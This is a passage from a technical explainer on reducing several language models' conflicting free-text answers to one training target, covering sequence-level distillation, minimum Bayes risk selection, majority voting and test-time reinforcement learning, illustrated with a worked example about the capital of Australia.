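# Turning several models' free-text answers into a single training target

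## Why several answers are reduced to one target, and what can be lost

Developers often train one language model (the student) on text that other language models (the teachers) wrote. With one teacher and one answer per question, the student learns that answer. Choosing what the student should learn is harder when several teachers give conflicting free-text answers to the same question and nobody has a trusted answer to check them against. Training still requires a definite target, so developers must first reduce the answers to one.

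Several models, or repeated samples from one model, supply a pool of candidate answers y₁, …, y_N to a question x. An aggregator, meaning any procedure that takes in the pool and returns one result, produces the target, and the student trains towards it. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses this design, with repeated samples from the student itself as the pool. Its aggregator can be switched from a model that writes a merged answer to a vote without changing the rest of the system. The paper calls the aggregated answer a pseudo-reference because it replaces the reference answer that an expert would otherwise have to write.

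### How a student learns from a teacher's text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a question with a finished answer and adjusts the student's parameters so that each token of that answer becomes more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it, which is about 0.7 for a token at 50% and about 4.6 for a token at 1%. When the finished answer comes from a teacher, fine-tuning is a form of distillation, which means training a student on a teacher's outputs. In reinforcement learning, the student produces several answers itself, some procedure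 scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), fine-tuning updates the model token by token, while reinforcement learning from feedback works on the whole response and can also steer the model away from bad responses.

### One text in place of a whole distribution

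The usual way of distilling through text comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a small translation model to imitate a large one. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible translation y of a sentence x, by minimising

−Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x), summed over every possible y,

where q is the teacher's distribution and p the student's. The number of possible translations grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush replaced q with a distribution that puts all its weight on one text ŷ, the teacher's most probable output. Even that text is too costly to find exactly. They approximated it with beam search, which extends a handful of promising partial sentences word by word and keeps the best. Every term of the sum but one then disappears, and the loss becomes

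−log p(ŷ|x),

which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

This is a crude approximation. A single output held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability for translation between English and German, and 2.3% between Thai and English. Keeping the five best outputs would have raised those shares only to 2.8% and 3.8%. Training on single outputs still raised one English–German student's score on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human translations, from 14.7 to 18.9 when the student chose the most likely word at each step. A student that learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities reached 15.4. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model does better when it uses its capacity on the region around the teacher's best output and ignores the rest. Consistent with this, the share of the student's probability held by its own top output rose from 0.9% to 16.9%. So a student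 trained on one text per question also becomes much more confident, which is useful when the text is right.

Training on a single output can also be justified without assuming that it is the best one. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that if the text is a random sample from the teacher, the fine-tuning loss is an unbiased estimate of the full distillation loss, apart from a term that does not depend on the student. Over many samples, the student would move towards the teacher's whole distribution. An aggregator selects or writes ŷ instead of sampling it at random, so this guarantee no longer holds, and the student moves towards the kinds of answers the aggregator tends to produce.

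There is also evidence that one text is too few. *Don't Throw Away Data* (Wang, Briakou et al., 2024) sampled 256 translations per sentence from one teacher, ranked them by their average similarity to the others, and trained students on the top n. For the smallest student, translating English to German, a learned quality score rose from 0.681 with one text to 0.702 with forty. A larger student with a teacher of its own size gained 0.003 with five texts, but the gain was gone at forty. Training on random samples from the teacher worked about as well as training on a single beam-search output, so the benefit came from the ranking as well as the number of texts.

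### Three kinds of target

Training on a text to imitate requires the least access to the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that it needs only the teacher's written output, not its token probabilities. However, the loss covers every token of the text, including wording choices that don't affect whether the answer is right.

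A soft target is a probability distribution over the next token. After the words "The capital is", a teacher might put 60% on one city and 35% on another, and the student learns both figures. The loss at that position is −Σ q(a) log p(a), summed over the tokens a in the vocabulary, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. It can therefore preserve a second-choice answer that a single text would leave out. Soft targets are harder to obtain, though, because many closed models do not expose the probabilities, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. Lambert adds that token-by-token methods often require teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. Teachers from different developers frequently split it differently.

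The target can also be a reference for scoring. The student writes its own answers instead of copying the target, and is rewarded when they agree with it. In the system of Jayalath and colleagues, the reward for a mathematics problem is 1 if the student's final result matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For health advice, a model first derives yes-or-no criteria from the reference, and the reward is the share of them that the student's answer meets. Scoring leaves the student freer in its wording than copying does, but if the reference for a mathematics problem is wrong, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.

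### Two pools and two losses

To illustrate the risks, suppose five models, A to E, answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra.

| Model | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The capital is Sydney | The capital is Sydney |
| B | The capital is Sydney | The capital is Sydney |
| C | The capital is Canberra | The capital is Canberra |
| D | Canberra is the seat of government | The capital is Sydney |
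| E | Parliament sits in Canberra | Parliament sits in Canberra |

In Pool 2, three models answer Sydney and two answer Canberra. Canberra is a correct minority answer, meaning a right answer that fewer models in the pool give than some wrong answer. An aggregator that follows the largest group makes Sydney the target, so the student is never trained on the correct answer that two of its teachers gave. If the three wrong answers had been Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, Canberra would lead with two votes and would not be a minority answer in this sense.

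In Pool 1, three of the five models are right, but each words its answer differently, while the two wrong models give the same sentence. A program that compares strings therefore counts two votes for Sydney and one for each correct answer. D and E are unusual valid phrasings, meaning correct answers worded very differently from the rest of the pool. The aggregator may not count them as votes for the answer they agree with, in which case the correct majority loses. A milder loss occurs even if the aggregator chooses "The capital is Canberra", because a student that imitates this target learns only one of the three correct wordings.

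Training makes both losses harder to reverse. Someone who picks one answer from the pool to show a reader can keep the other four and return to them. The training loss, −log p(ŷ|x), includes only ŷ from the pool. Because a model's probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of "Sydney" also lowers the total probability of the other continuations, including "Canberra".

If the student is trained on all five answers, the average of −log p(yᵢ|x) is lowest when it reproduces their frequencies. On Pool 2 it would then answer Sydney three times in five, which preserves the minority answer but also the error. Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, since rewarding "Canberra" requires deciding whether it is right. Lambert describes a current method that does keep the teachers separate, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, every teacher supplies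 token probabilities along it, and weights set according to the prompt determine how much each teacher counts. The method needs those probabilities, and somebody has to choose the weights. That choice is fairly natural when the teachers specialize in mathematics or code, but with five general models and a question about Australia, it again requires deciding which answers to trust.

### Why free text is harder to count than multiple choice

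Free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted, whereas multiple-choice answers can simply be counted by letter. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which are three wordings of the same answer. The paper groups answers by mutual entailment, meaning that two answers belong together if each implies the other. It used this method on repeated samples from one model to detect made-up answers, and the method outperformed measures that ignored meaning.

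The procedure also mistakenly separated answers that agree for most purposes. Asked when a television service launched, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another, and the procedure treated these as different answers. It could make the same mistake with the Australian pools. As a reply to the question, "Parliament sits in Canberra" plainly points to Canberra, but it does not strictly imply that Canberra is the capital. The Dutch parliament, for example, sits in The Hague, although the capital is Amsterdam. The problem is worse for longer answers, because two paragraphs can agree on four claims and differ on the fifth.

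Similarity scores avoid the yes-or-no decision, but they measure resemblance, and a wrong answer can closely resemble a correct one. By shared words, "The capital is Canberra" is closer to "The capital is Sydney" than to "Parliament sits in Canberra". *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared the free-text answers of 15 models with expert references on 737 legal questions. BERTScore, a similarity measure meant to credit paraphrases, ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717 across the models. Judge models that checked the facts against the reference gave average scores from 0.309 to 0.451. An aggregator that used only resemblance would have had little basis for separating the better answers from the worse.

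### Selection and synthesis

Selection returns one of the pool's answers unchanged. Minimum Bayes risk selection picks the answer with the highest average similarity to the rest, voting picks the content that most answers share, and universal self-consistency has a language model read the pool and pick the most consistent answer. In synthesis, a merging model reads the whole pool and combines its content into a new answer. Fusing token probabilities is neither selection nor synthesis, because it produces a soft target instead of a finished answer.

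The difference matters because selection cannot produce a correct answer when every answer in the pool is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most pass@N, the share of questions on which at least one of N answers is correct. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes this limit as 1−β, where β is the rate at which every model fails on the same question, and measured β for 67 frontier models. On open-ended mathematics, β was 0.052, more than double the 0.023 that a statistical model of their shared errors predicted. All the models fail together on hard questions more often than pairwise comparisons suggest. Synthesis can in principle exceed the pass@N limit by combining a correct step from one answer with a correct result from another, but it can also introduce an error that none of the answers contained.

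### Several models, or one model several times

Much of the evidence about aggregation comes from repeated samples of a single model, because they are cheap and easy to collect. Such samples tend to repeat the model's systematic mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates*, a study of voting in competition mathematics, expresses the effect as a number of effective votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent votes, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates. By the same formula even an unlimited number of attempts would be worth only about 3.3. If one model believes that the capital is Sydney, sampling it fifty times mostly yields more Sydney.

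Different models' errors are less independent than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models that both answered the same multiple-choice question incorrectly. If each model picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. The models chose the same wrong answer more often than that, up to 97% of the time for two closely related Llama models. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

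Models in a mixed pool also differ in quality, and the weaker ones can make the combined answer worse. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues gave a merging model either one answer from each of six models or six samples from the strongest of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with a reference, answers merged from the mixed pool won 59.1% of comparisons, and those merged from the single-model pool won 65.7%. The six models' own win rates ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%, so mixing them lowered the average quality of the answers being merged. Voting has a similar problem, since several weaker models can outvote a strong one. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models on medical multiple-choice questions scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Neither experiment trained a student on the combined answers.

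*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) ran the same comparison across thousands of groups drawn from 30 models, again on multiple choice and without training. In every group, at least one member correctly answered questions that the best member missed. Yet a vote of three beat the best member in only 9.98% of groups. The test is somewhat unfair to voting, because identifying the best member requires an answer key. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.71% of groups. A developer without trusted answers can't choose the best member even this way, and might reasonably prefer a vote to guessing which teacher to believe.

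The loss is clearest in a set of 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, the best single model on 90.5%, and the majority vote on 84.3%. So on about one question in seven, the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared misconceptions, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They conclude that no unsupervised rule can recover the lost answers, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, since majority vote was the only rule they tried.

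## Choosing the most central answer: minimum Bayes risk in machine translation

All but the shortest sentences have many correct translations, so two translators rarely write the same one, and counting identical answers helps little. Minimum Bayes risk selection (MBR) compares every candidate with all the others and picks the one with the highest average similarity. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, trace the method to speech recognition in the late 1990s and statistical translation in the early 2000s. Translation researchers have done much of the work on using MBR to train student models, usually with repeated samples from one model.

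### The formula and its cost

The name comes from decision theory. Someone has to give one answer ŷ to a question x without knowing the right answer y. The loss L(y, ŷ) measures how bad ŷ is if y is right, and the Bayes risk of ŷ is its expected loss:

R(ŷ) = Σ P(y|x) L(y, ŷ), summed over every possible y,

where P(y|x) is the probability that y is right. Nobody knows P, so in practice the pool replaces it. Developers also usually replace the loss with a utility function u(h, r), a score for how good a candidate h is if r is the reference. From a pool y₁, …, y_N, MBR then selects the candidate yᵢ with the highest value of

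(1 / (N − 1)) Σ u(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over every j other than i.

Many papers compare each candidate with itself as well. This doesn't change the winner as long as every answer is equally similar to itself.

Each answer in the pool is therefore both a candidate and a reference for the others. Wang and colleagues, whose study of training on several translations was discussed in the previous section, call the chosen answer the most central sample. If the answers were points on a map, with similar answers close together, MBR would pick the point with the smallest average distance to the rest.

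The weak step is replacing P with the pool. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) starts from the true distribution of valid responses and concludes that MBR selects the optimal candidate. That follows only if the pool resembles a sample of valid responses. A larger pool does not guarantee this, because, as *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains, more samples bring the estimate closer to the model's own distribution, which includes its systematic mistakes.

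MBR also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size. With 256 candidates there are 256 × 255 = 65,280 comparisons per sentence, or about two billion for 30,000 sentences. When the utility function is a neural network, each comparison requires running it once. A quality-estimation (QE) score needs only 256 runs per sentence, because it rates each candidate against the source sentence without any reference. Some systems combine the two, using a fast score to discard weak candidates before comparing the rest in pairs.

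### The two pools, scored

The Australian pools from the previous section are small enough to work through by hand. A simple utility function is word-overlap F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. "The capital is Canberra" has four words and "Canberra is the seat of government" has six. They share three, so their score is 6/10 = 0.60. For Pool 1, where A and B answered Sydney and the other three answered Canberra, the scores are:

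| Candidate | with A | with B | with C | with D | with E | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: The capital is Sydney | – | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.15 |
| B: The capital is Sydney | 1.00 | – | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.15 |
| C: The capital is Canberra | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.35 |
| D: Canberra is the seat of government | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| E: Parliament sits in Canberra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | – | 0.45 |

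C scores highest, so the student learns the right answer in its plainest wording. But the margin is small, and 1.50 of C's 2.35 points come from the two wrong answers, which use the same sentence pattern. Without D, C and A would tie at 1.75. E is correct but scores far below both wrong answers, because it shares no words with them and only one with each of the other correct answers.

In Pool 2, D also answers "The capital is Sydney". Each Sydney answer now scores 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.00 = 2.75, and C scores 3 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.50, so the method selects a wrong answer as the target and discards the correct minority answer.

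A better utility function would solve only one of these problems. Suppose u were 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. In Pool 1, the three correct answers would then score 2 each and the wrong ones 1 each, so E's unusual wording would no longer count against it. In Pool 2, Sydney would score 2 and Canberra 1, so MBR would still choose Sydney, because measuring agreement more accurately doesn't help an answer that most of the pool disagrees with.

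Removing duplicates before scoring would reverse the result in Pool 2, with Canberra at 1.00 and Sydney at 0.75. But this reversal depends on how the answers happen to be worded, and removing duplicates discards the information that three models agreed. Duplicates matter less for long translations, which rarely match exactly.

### Pools from several models

Bertsch and colleagues show that several methods known by other names are special cases of MBR. They describe MBR by four choices: which answers can win, which answers serve as references, which utility function compares them, and how much weight each reference has. If the utility function is exact match, the most frequent answer wins, so voting is a form of MBR. Range voting, in which every voter scores every candidate, is also a form of MBR, with the references as the voters.

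Kobayashi's 2018 method, Post-Ensemble, takes an output from each of several text generators and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest. Bertsch and colleagues interpret this as MBR on a mixture of the models' distributions, with a weight for each model that developers usually set equal. Averaging the models' probabilities token by token is not a case of MBR, because it happens before any answer is complete.

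Weighting the models unequally could let a correct minority answer win, but the weights would have to differ a lot. If each answer in Pool 2 also counts as a reference for itself, and model C has weight w while the others have weight 1, Sydney scores 3 + 0.75w and "The capital is Canberra" scores 2.5 + w. Canberra wins only if w is greater than 2, so a developer would need a reason to trust C more than twice as much as any other teacher.

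A developer can also use different sets for the candidates and the references. Bertsch and colleagues recommend a broad, representative set of references and a narrower set of good candidates. A developer who has several teachers and knows which is strongest could take candidates only from that teacher and use every teacher's answers as references.

### Training a student on the winners

*MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) used MBR to produce training targets for English–German translation. For each source sentence, a teacher sampled 256 translations. The utility function was BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation against a reference. The student, a 375-million-parameter translation model, then trained on the selected translation by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards it translated with beam search, so the quadratic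 computation was needed only once, when preparing the data.

The student was its own teacher in some runs, while others used PaLM-2 Bison, a Google language model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on human translations. They measured quality mainly with COMET20, the 2020 version of COMET, another learned score.

| What the student trained on | Source sentences | COMET20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
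| Nothing further (base model) | – | 57.79 |
| Its own beam-search output | 30,000 | 57.08 |
| Its own MBR output | 30,000 | 58.02 |
| Human translations | 30,000 | 60.95 |
| Its own MBR output | 200,000 | 59.94 |
| PaLM-2's MBR output | 200,000 | 63.51 |

On the same 30,000 sentences, training the model on its own beam-search output made it slightly worse, while training it on its own MBR output made it slightly better, though the gain of 0.23 was not statistically significant. The larger gains came from more sentences and a better teacher.

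The student trained on PaLM-2's output beat the one trained on human translations, but it also had almost seven times as many training sentences, and PaLM-2 had itself learned from the human translations. Two other runs isolate the effect of selection better. Both started from the student already trained on human translations. Further training on PaLM-2's greedy output, which takes the most probable token at each step, brought its score to 61.61, while further training on PaLM-2's MBR output brought it to 63.62. With the same teacher, choosing the central translation therefore added about two points.

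Finkelstein and colleagues also trained students on the translations with the highest QE score. With the base model as its own teacher, QE worked better than MBR, scoring 60.49 against 59.94 on the larger set. With PaLM-2 as teacher, MBR worked better, scoring 63.51 against 62.34. They guess that MBR needs good samples because it also uses them as references. A weak model's translations are poor substitutes for human ones, so comparing candidates with them may not help and may even do harm. A QE score doesn't depend on the other samples. Lyu and colleagues later found support for this idea in a related task, marking the errors in translations. When they compared the candidates with a human annotation instead of with each other, the chosen candidate's sentence-level accuracy rose from 0.571 to 0.845 on a scale from 0 to 1. They caution that this result is optimistic because they used the same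 annotation to evaluate the chosen candidate.

### Why BLEURT cannot judge the result

Finkelstein and colleagues had used BLEURT to choose the targets, so they did not trust it to evaluate the students. Suppose BLEURT overrates a certain phrase. Among 256 candidates, those with that phrase are more likely to be selected, and the student learns to use it. BLEURT will then overrate the student's translations, just as it overrated the targets.

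Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that COMET20 is only partly independent of BLEURT, because it was trained on the same human ratings. They therefore hired nine professional translators to mark errors. The average error score fell from 1.422 for the base model to 1.183 after training on human translations and 1.085 after further training on PaLM-2 translations chosen by QE. The human evaluation included no student trained on MBR output, so the evidence that MBR beats QE with a strong teacher comes only from automatic scores, at least one of which may be biased towards MBR.

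Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that evaluating with a different neural metric does not solve the problem. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected one with various utility functions, and had human raters mark errors in the selected translations for six language pairs. They did not train a student. MBR with a single learned metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. From Chinese to English, raters judged the translations chosen with the metric MetricX significantly worse than the greedy ones, although other neural metrics had scored them significantly better.

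Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR output, and *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) still describes its advantage as consistent. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older gains came mostly from fluency and style. Newer language models are already fluent when they decode greedily, so there is less to gain, and the errors introduced by the metric matter more. Only one person rated each translation, but the result is a reason not to rely on automatic scores. The organisers of the annual WMT translation competition likewise warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use MBR or QE, and they base the official ranking on human evaluation.

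### Training on several central translations

The winner is one of 256 scored translations, and the scoring has already paid for a ranking of the other 255. Wang and colleagues used more of it. Their method of training on the top n translations, called MBR-n, has the loss

−(1/n) Σ log p(y|x), summed over those n translations.

The gains in the previous section were measured with BLEURT, which had also been used to rank the targets. Scores on other metrics rose too. On a development set, the smallest student's COMET22 score rose from 0.743 with one target to 0.784 with forty, and its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human translations, rose from 16.2 to 20.9. A student trained the ordinary way, on beam-search output, had a BLEU score of 19.5, which is higher than with one MBR target but lower than with forty.

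With forty targets per sentence, the student also needed only about a third as many source sentences as with one MBR target, and about a fifteenth as many as with beam-search output. A stronger teacher was not always better, though. The smallest student reached a BLEURT score of 0.702 with forty targets from the smallest teacher, but 0.676 with the largest teacher. A small student may therefore be unable to make full use of a pool of the strongest available models.

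To compare how varied the students' translations were, Wang and colleagues drew five translations per sentence from each student and measured how much they overlapped. Students trained on beam-search output varied least, as expected. Those trained on a single MBR target varied most, and variety decreased as n, the number of targets per sentence, rose, although more targets might be expected to increase it. This surprised Wang and colleagues, who leave it as an open question. One possible explanation, which their experiments don't test, is that forty similar targets per sentence make a student's predictions more certain, while a single target leaves them uncertain.

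Keeping more of the top-ranked answers isn't a way to preserve minority answers either. In Pool 1, the three highest-ranked answers are C, A and B, so a training set made from them would contain Sydney twice and Canberra once, and would leave out the correct answers D and E. This is less of a problem in translation, where the top forty of 256 samples are often different wordings of much the same content.

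### Blind spots in the utility function

MBR chooses the answer that is most central according to the utility function. If that function hardly responds to some kind of error, the target can get a fact wrong even when the pool gets it right. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, showed this for COMET with pools of 100 samples, translating between English and German. In one example, a German sentence said that a musician named Green left a band in 1970, but the translation that MBR chose with COMET gave the year as 1980, although most of the samples in such cases had the right number.

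They then checked the numbers in the chosen translations by hand. With BLEU as the utility function, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for a score based mainly on shared character sequences. The rate was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version. Names showed a similar pattern.

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to a human translation and measured how its average COMET score against the same 100 samples changed. Replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024 for translations into English and by 0.011 for those into German. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180, respectively. The samples in a pool differ in many ways at once, so if a wrong year lowers a sample's score this little, a slightly more typical choice of words is enough to outweigh it.

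Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it on about 61,000 additional examples with corrupted numbers and names. This made it more sensitive to such errors, but still not sensitive enough, particularly when only a single digit changed.

This differs from how the correct answer was lost in Pool 2, because here the right year had a majority. Kovacs and colleagues describe an error closer to Pool 2. MetricX compares a candidate only with the other candidates and doesn't use the source sentence, so a fluent mistake that many samples share gets a high score. In one of their examples, a Chinese seller says an order has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

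Kovacs and colleagues addressed this by ranking the 128 candidates separately under several metrics and choosing the one with the best average rank. Human raters found the resulting translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. They think this works because different metrics overrate different bad translations. Using several metrics would not help with a mistake that most of the candidates share, since every metric would then compare the candidates with references that mostly contain the same mistake.

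### Compromises between different kinds of answer

Translations of one sentence have the same content, but the pool of answers to a more open question may contain several kinds of valid answer, and the most central one may lie between them. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Two candidates contain instructions, three contain an email, and one mixes the two. Standard MBR with BLEURT selects the mixture, which violates the prompt but resembles all the other candidates.

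Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 pools in which the answers differed in a known way, such as the emotion they expressed or whether they were a list or a paragraph. They measured how often the MBR winner was also the most central answer of its own kind, which was 36% of the time with BERTScore as the utility function and 48% with BLEURT. They propose changing the utility function so that a candidate gets most of its credit from answers of the same kind. In the router example, MBR then chooses one of the emails. The change increased win rates against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. It avoids poor compromises, but it tends to favour the largest group, so it would not help when only a minority of the answers are correct.

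*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) instead converts the pool of answers into a structured form suited to the task and computes the lowest-risk answer in that form, which need not match anything the model wrote. This synthesis performed better than selecting from the original texts. However, it requires a structured form, and many free-text questions have no obvious one.

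### Language models as the utility function

Scores such as BLEURT suit translation, but most of them ignore what a prompt asked for. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, replaced them with a judge, the language model Prometheus-2-7B. The judge reads the prompt, a scoring guide, a candidate answer and a reference answer, then scores the candidate from 1 to 5. They drew 30 answers per prompt from each of five Llama models and used every answer as a reference for the others.

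MBR with an LLM judge raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 3.6 percentage points over greedy decoding. MBR with BERTScore gained 1.5 points, and MBR with word overlap gained 1.3. Choosing the answer that the same judge scored highest without a reference gained 1.7. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the judge worked better with references. Judges may be better at grading with a reference, even an imperfect one. Averaging over many references may also cancel out some of the judge's individual mistakes.

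The gains were largest for writing and smaller for mathematics and code. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to hard problems having few correct answers in the pool, and partly to judges that cannot follow difficult reasoning. When correct answers are in the minority, a better judge might even make things worse. If the reference is the wrong answer "The capital is Sydney", a judge that follows it faithfully will give "The capital is Canberra" a low score.

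### Training on the best and the worst candidate

Wu and colleagues also trained two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on their own outputs, scored by MBR. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the answer with the highest MBR score with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. For each pair, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring of twelve candidates. After three rounds with 3,000 new prompts each, the smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 5.2% to 8.9% with DPO, but only to 6.5% with fine-tuning. The larger model rose from 8.2% to 15.3% with DPO, exceeding the 13.6% that the original model achieved when MBR selected its answers at inference time.

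Lyu and colleagues obtained a similar result with a newer and larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Each candidate was a list of the errors in a translation, with their positions and severity. If the reference contains no errors, the usual utility function for this task gives zero to any candidate that marks one, however minor. They replaced it with a graded function. With 256 candidates, MBR then ranked translation systems more accurately (0.848) than greedy decoding (0.820) or a vote for the most frequent list (0.831). A student trained with DPO on the best and worst candidates reached 0.857 with greedy decoding, without needing the 256 candidates. The errors it marked also matched human ones slightly better than MBR's did, but Lyu and colleagues measured this with the utility function itself, which they acknowledge favours their method.

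DPO uses more of the ranking than fine-tuning on the winner does, which creates a new risk for unusual phrasings. It trains the student to avoid the lowest-scoring answer, which fine-tuning would only leave out. With word overlap as the utility function, that answer is "Parliament sits in Canberra" in both Australian pools. DPO would therefore train the student to prefer another correct answer over it in Pool 1, and to prefer "The capital is Sydney" over it in Pool 2. A judge that understands paraphrases would reduce the problem in Pool 1, but in Pool 2 it would still rank both correct answers below "The capital is Sydney".

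### Judging candidates from several systems directly

Recent translation systems also pool candidates from different models. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text eight times, with each new attempt revising the last. A judge model compared the candidates in pairs, and the team submitted the one with the best win-loss record. To save computation, the team found a winner within each model family and then compared only these two winners with the other family's candidates, which took 142 judgements instead of 240. The team did not train a student on the results.

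Like MBR, the method compares candidates in pairs, but no candidate serves as a reference. The judge receives the source text and picks the better of two translations, so the result depends on the judge's knowledge, and a candidate gains nothing from resembling the others. In Pool 2, a judge that correctly identified the capital of Australia would choose Canberra over Sydney in every comparison, although Sydney has the majority. A judge that misidentified the capital as Sydney would choose Sydney every time. In the Amsterdam system, the judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had also written half of the candidates, so its choices may have been biased towards its own translations.

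Before choosing this method, the team tested judges and learned metrics on pools of eight translations, drawn from as many as 18 systems, that human experts had already rated. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with the human ranking) to 100 (perfect agreement), the best metric scored 5.2 for English to Chinese and 8.6 for English to Russian, while the best judges scored 23.1 and 30.8. These metrics rated each translation on its own, so the test is evidence against QE selection more than against MBR. Even the judges were far from reliable. At best, a judge picked the translation that the experts rated highest in 22% of the Chinese pools and 37% of the Russian ones, compared with about 12.5% for a random choice.

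## Voting on whole answers: majority labels in reinforcement learning

Voting, the exact-match case of minimum Bayes risk selection, works best when a program can extract a short final answer, such as a number or a name, from each text, so most experiments that train on votes use mathematics problems. These experiments also usually sample all the answers from one model, the same one being trained.

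### Self-consistency

Language models often solve hard problems better if they write out their reasoning before the final answer. Self-consistency, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2022, samples several such texts for one question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. If r is a line of reasoning and a is a final answer, the model's total probability for a is

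P(a|x) = Σ P(r, a|x), summed over every r,

and the vote estimates which a has the highest total. This can differ from the answer in the model's single most probable text. Suppose that text has a probability of 10% and ends in 12, while eight other texts have 5% each and end in 15. The vote will tend to return 15, which has 40% in total.

Self-consistency originally only chose an answer and left the model unchanged. Researchers later fine-tuned models on their own majority answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, note that this improved accuracy but these methods usually stopped after one or a few rounds.

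### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead repeats the vote throughout training. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on a test's questions without the answer key. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common one becomes the label. The model then trains on 32 of the 64 answers, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. The updated model produces the votes for the next round.

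Training updates the model according to each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question. In Pool 2 of the Australian example, three models answer Sydney and two answer Canberra. If these were five samples from one model, the average reward would be 0.6, so each Sydney answer would have an advantage of +0.4 and each Canberra answer −0.6. Training would therefore make the wrong answer more likely and the correct minority answer less likely.

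The method nevertheless improved accuracy a great deal on most tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on each test. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
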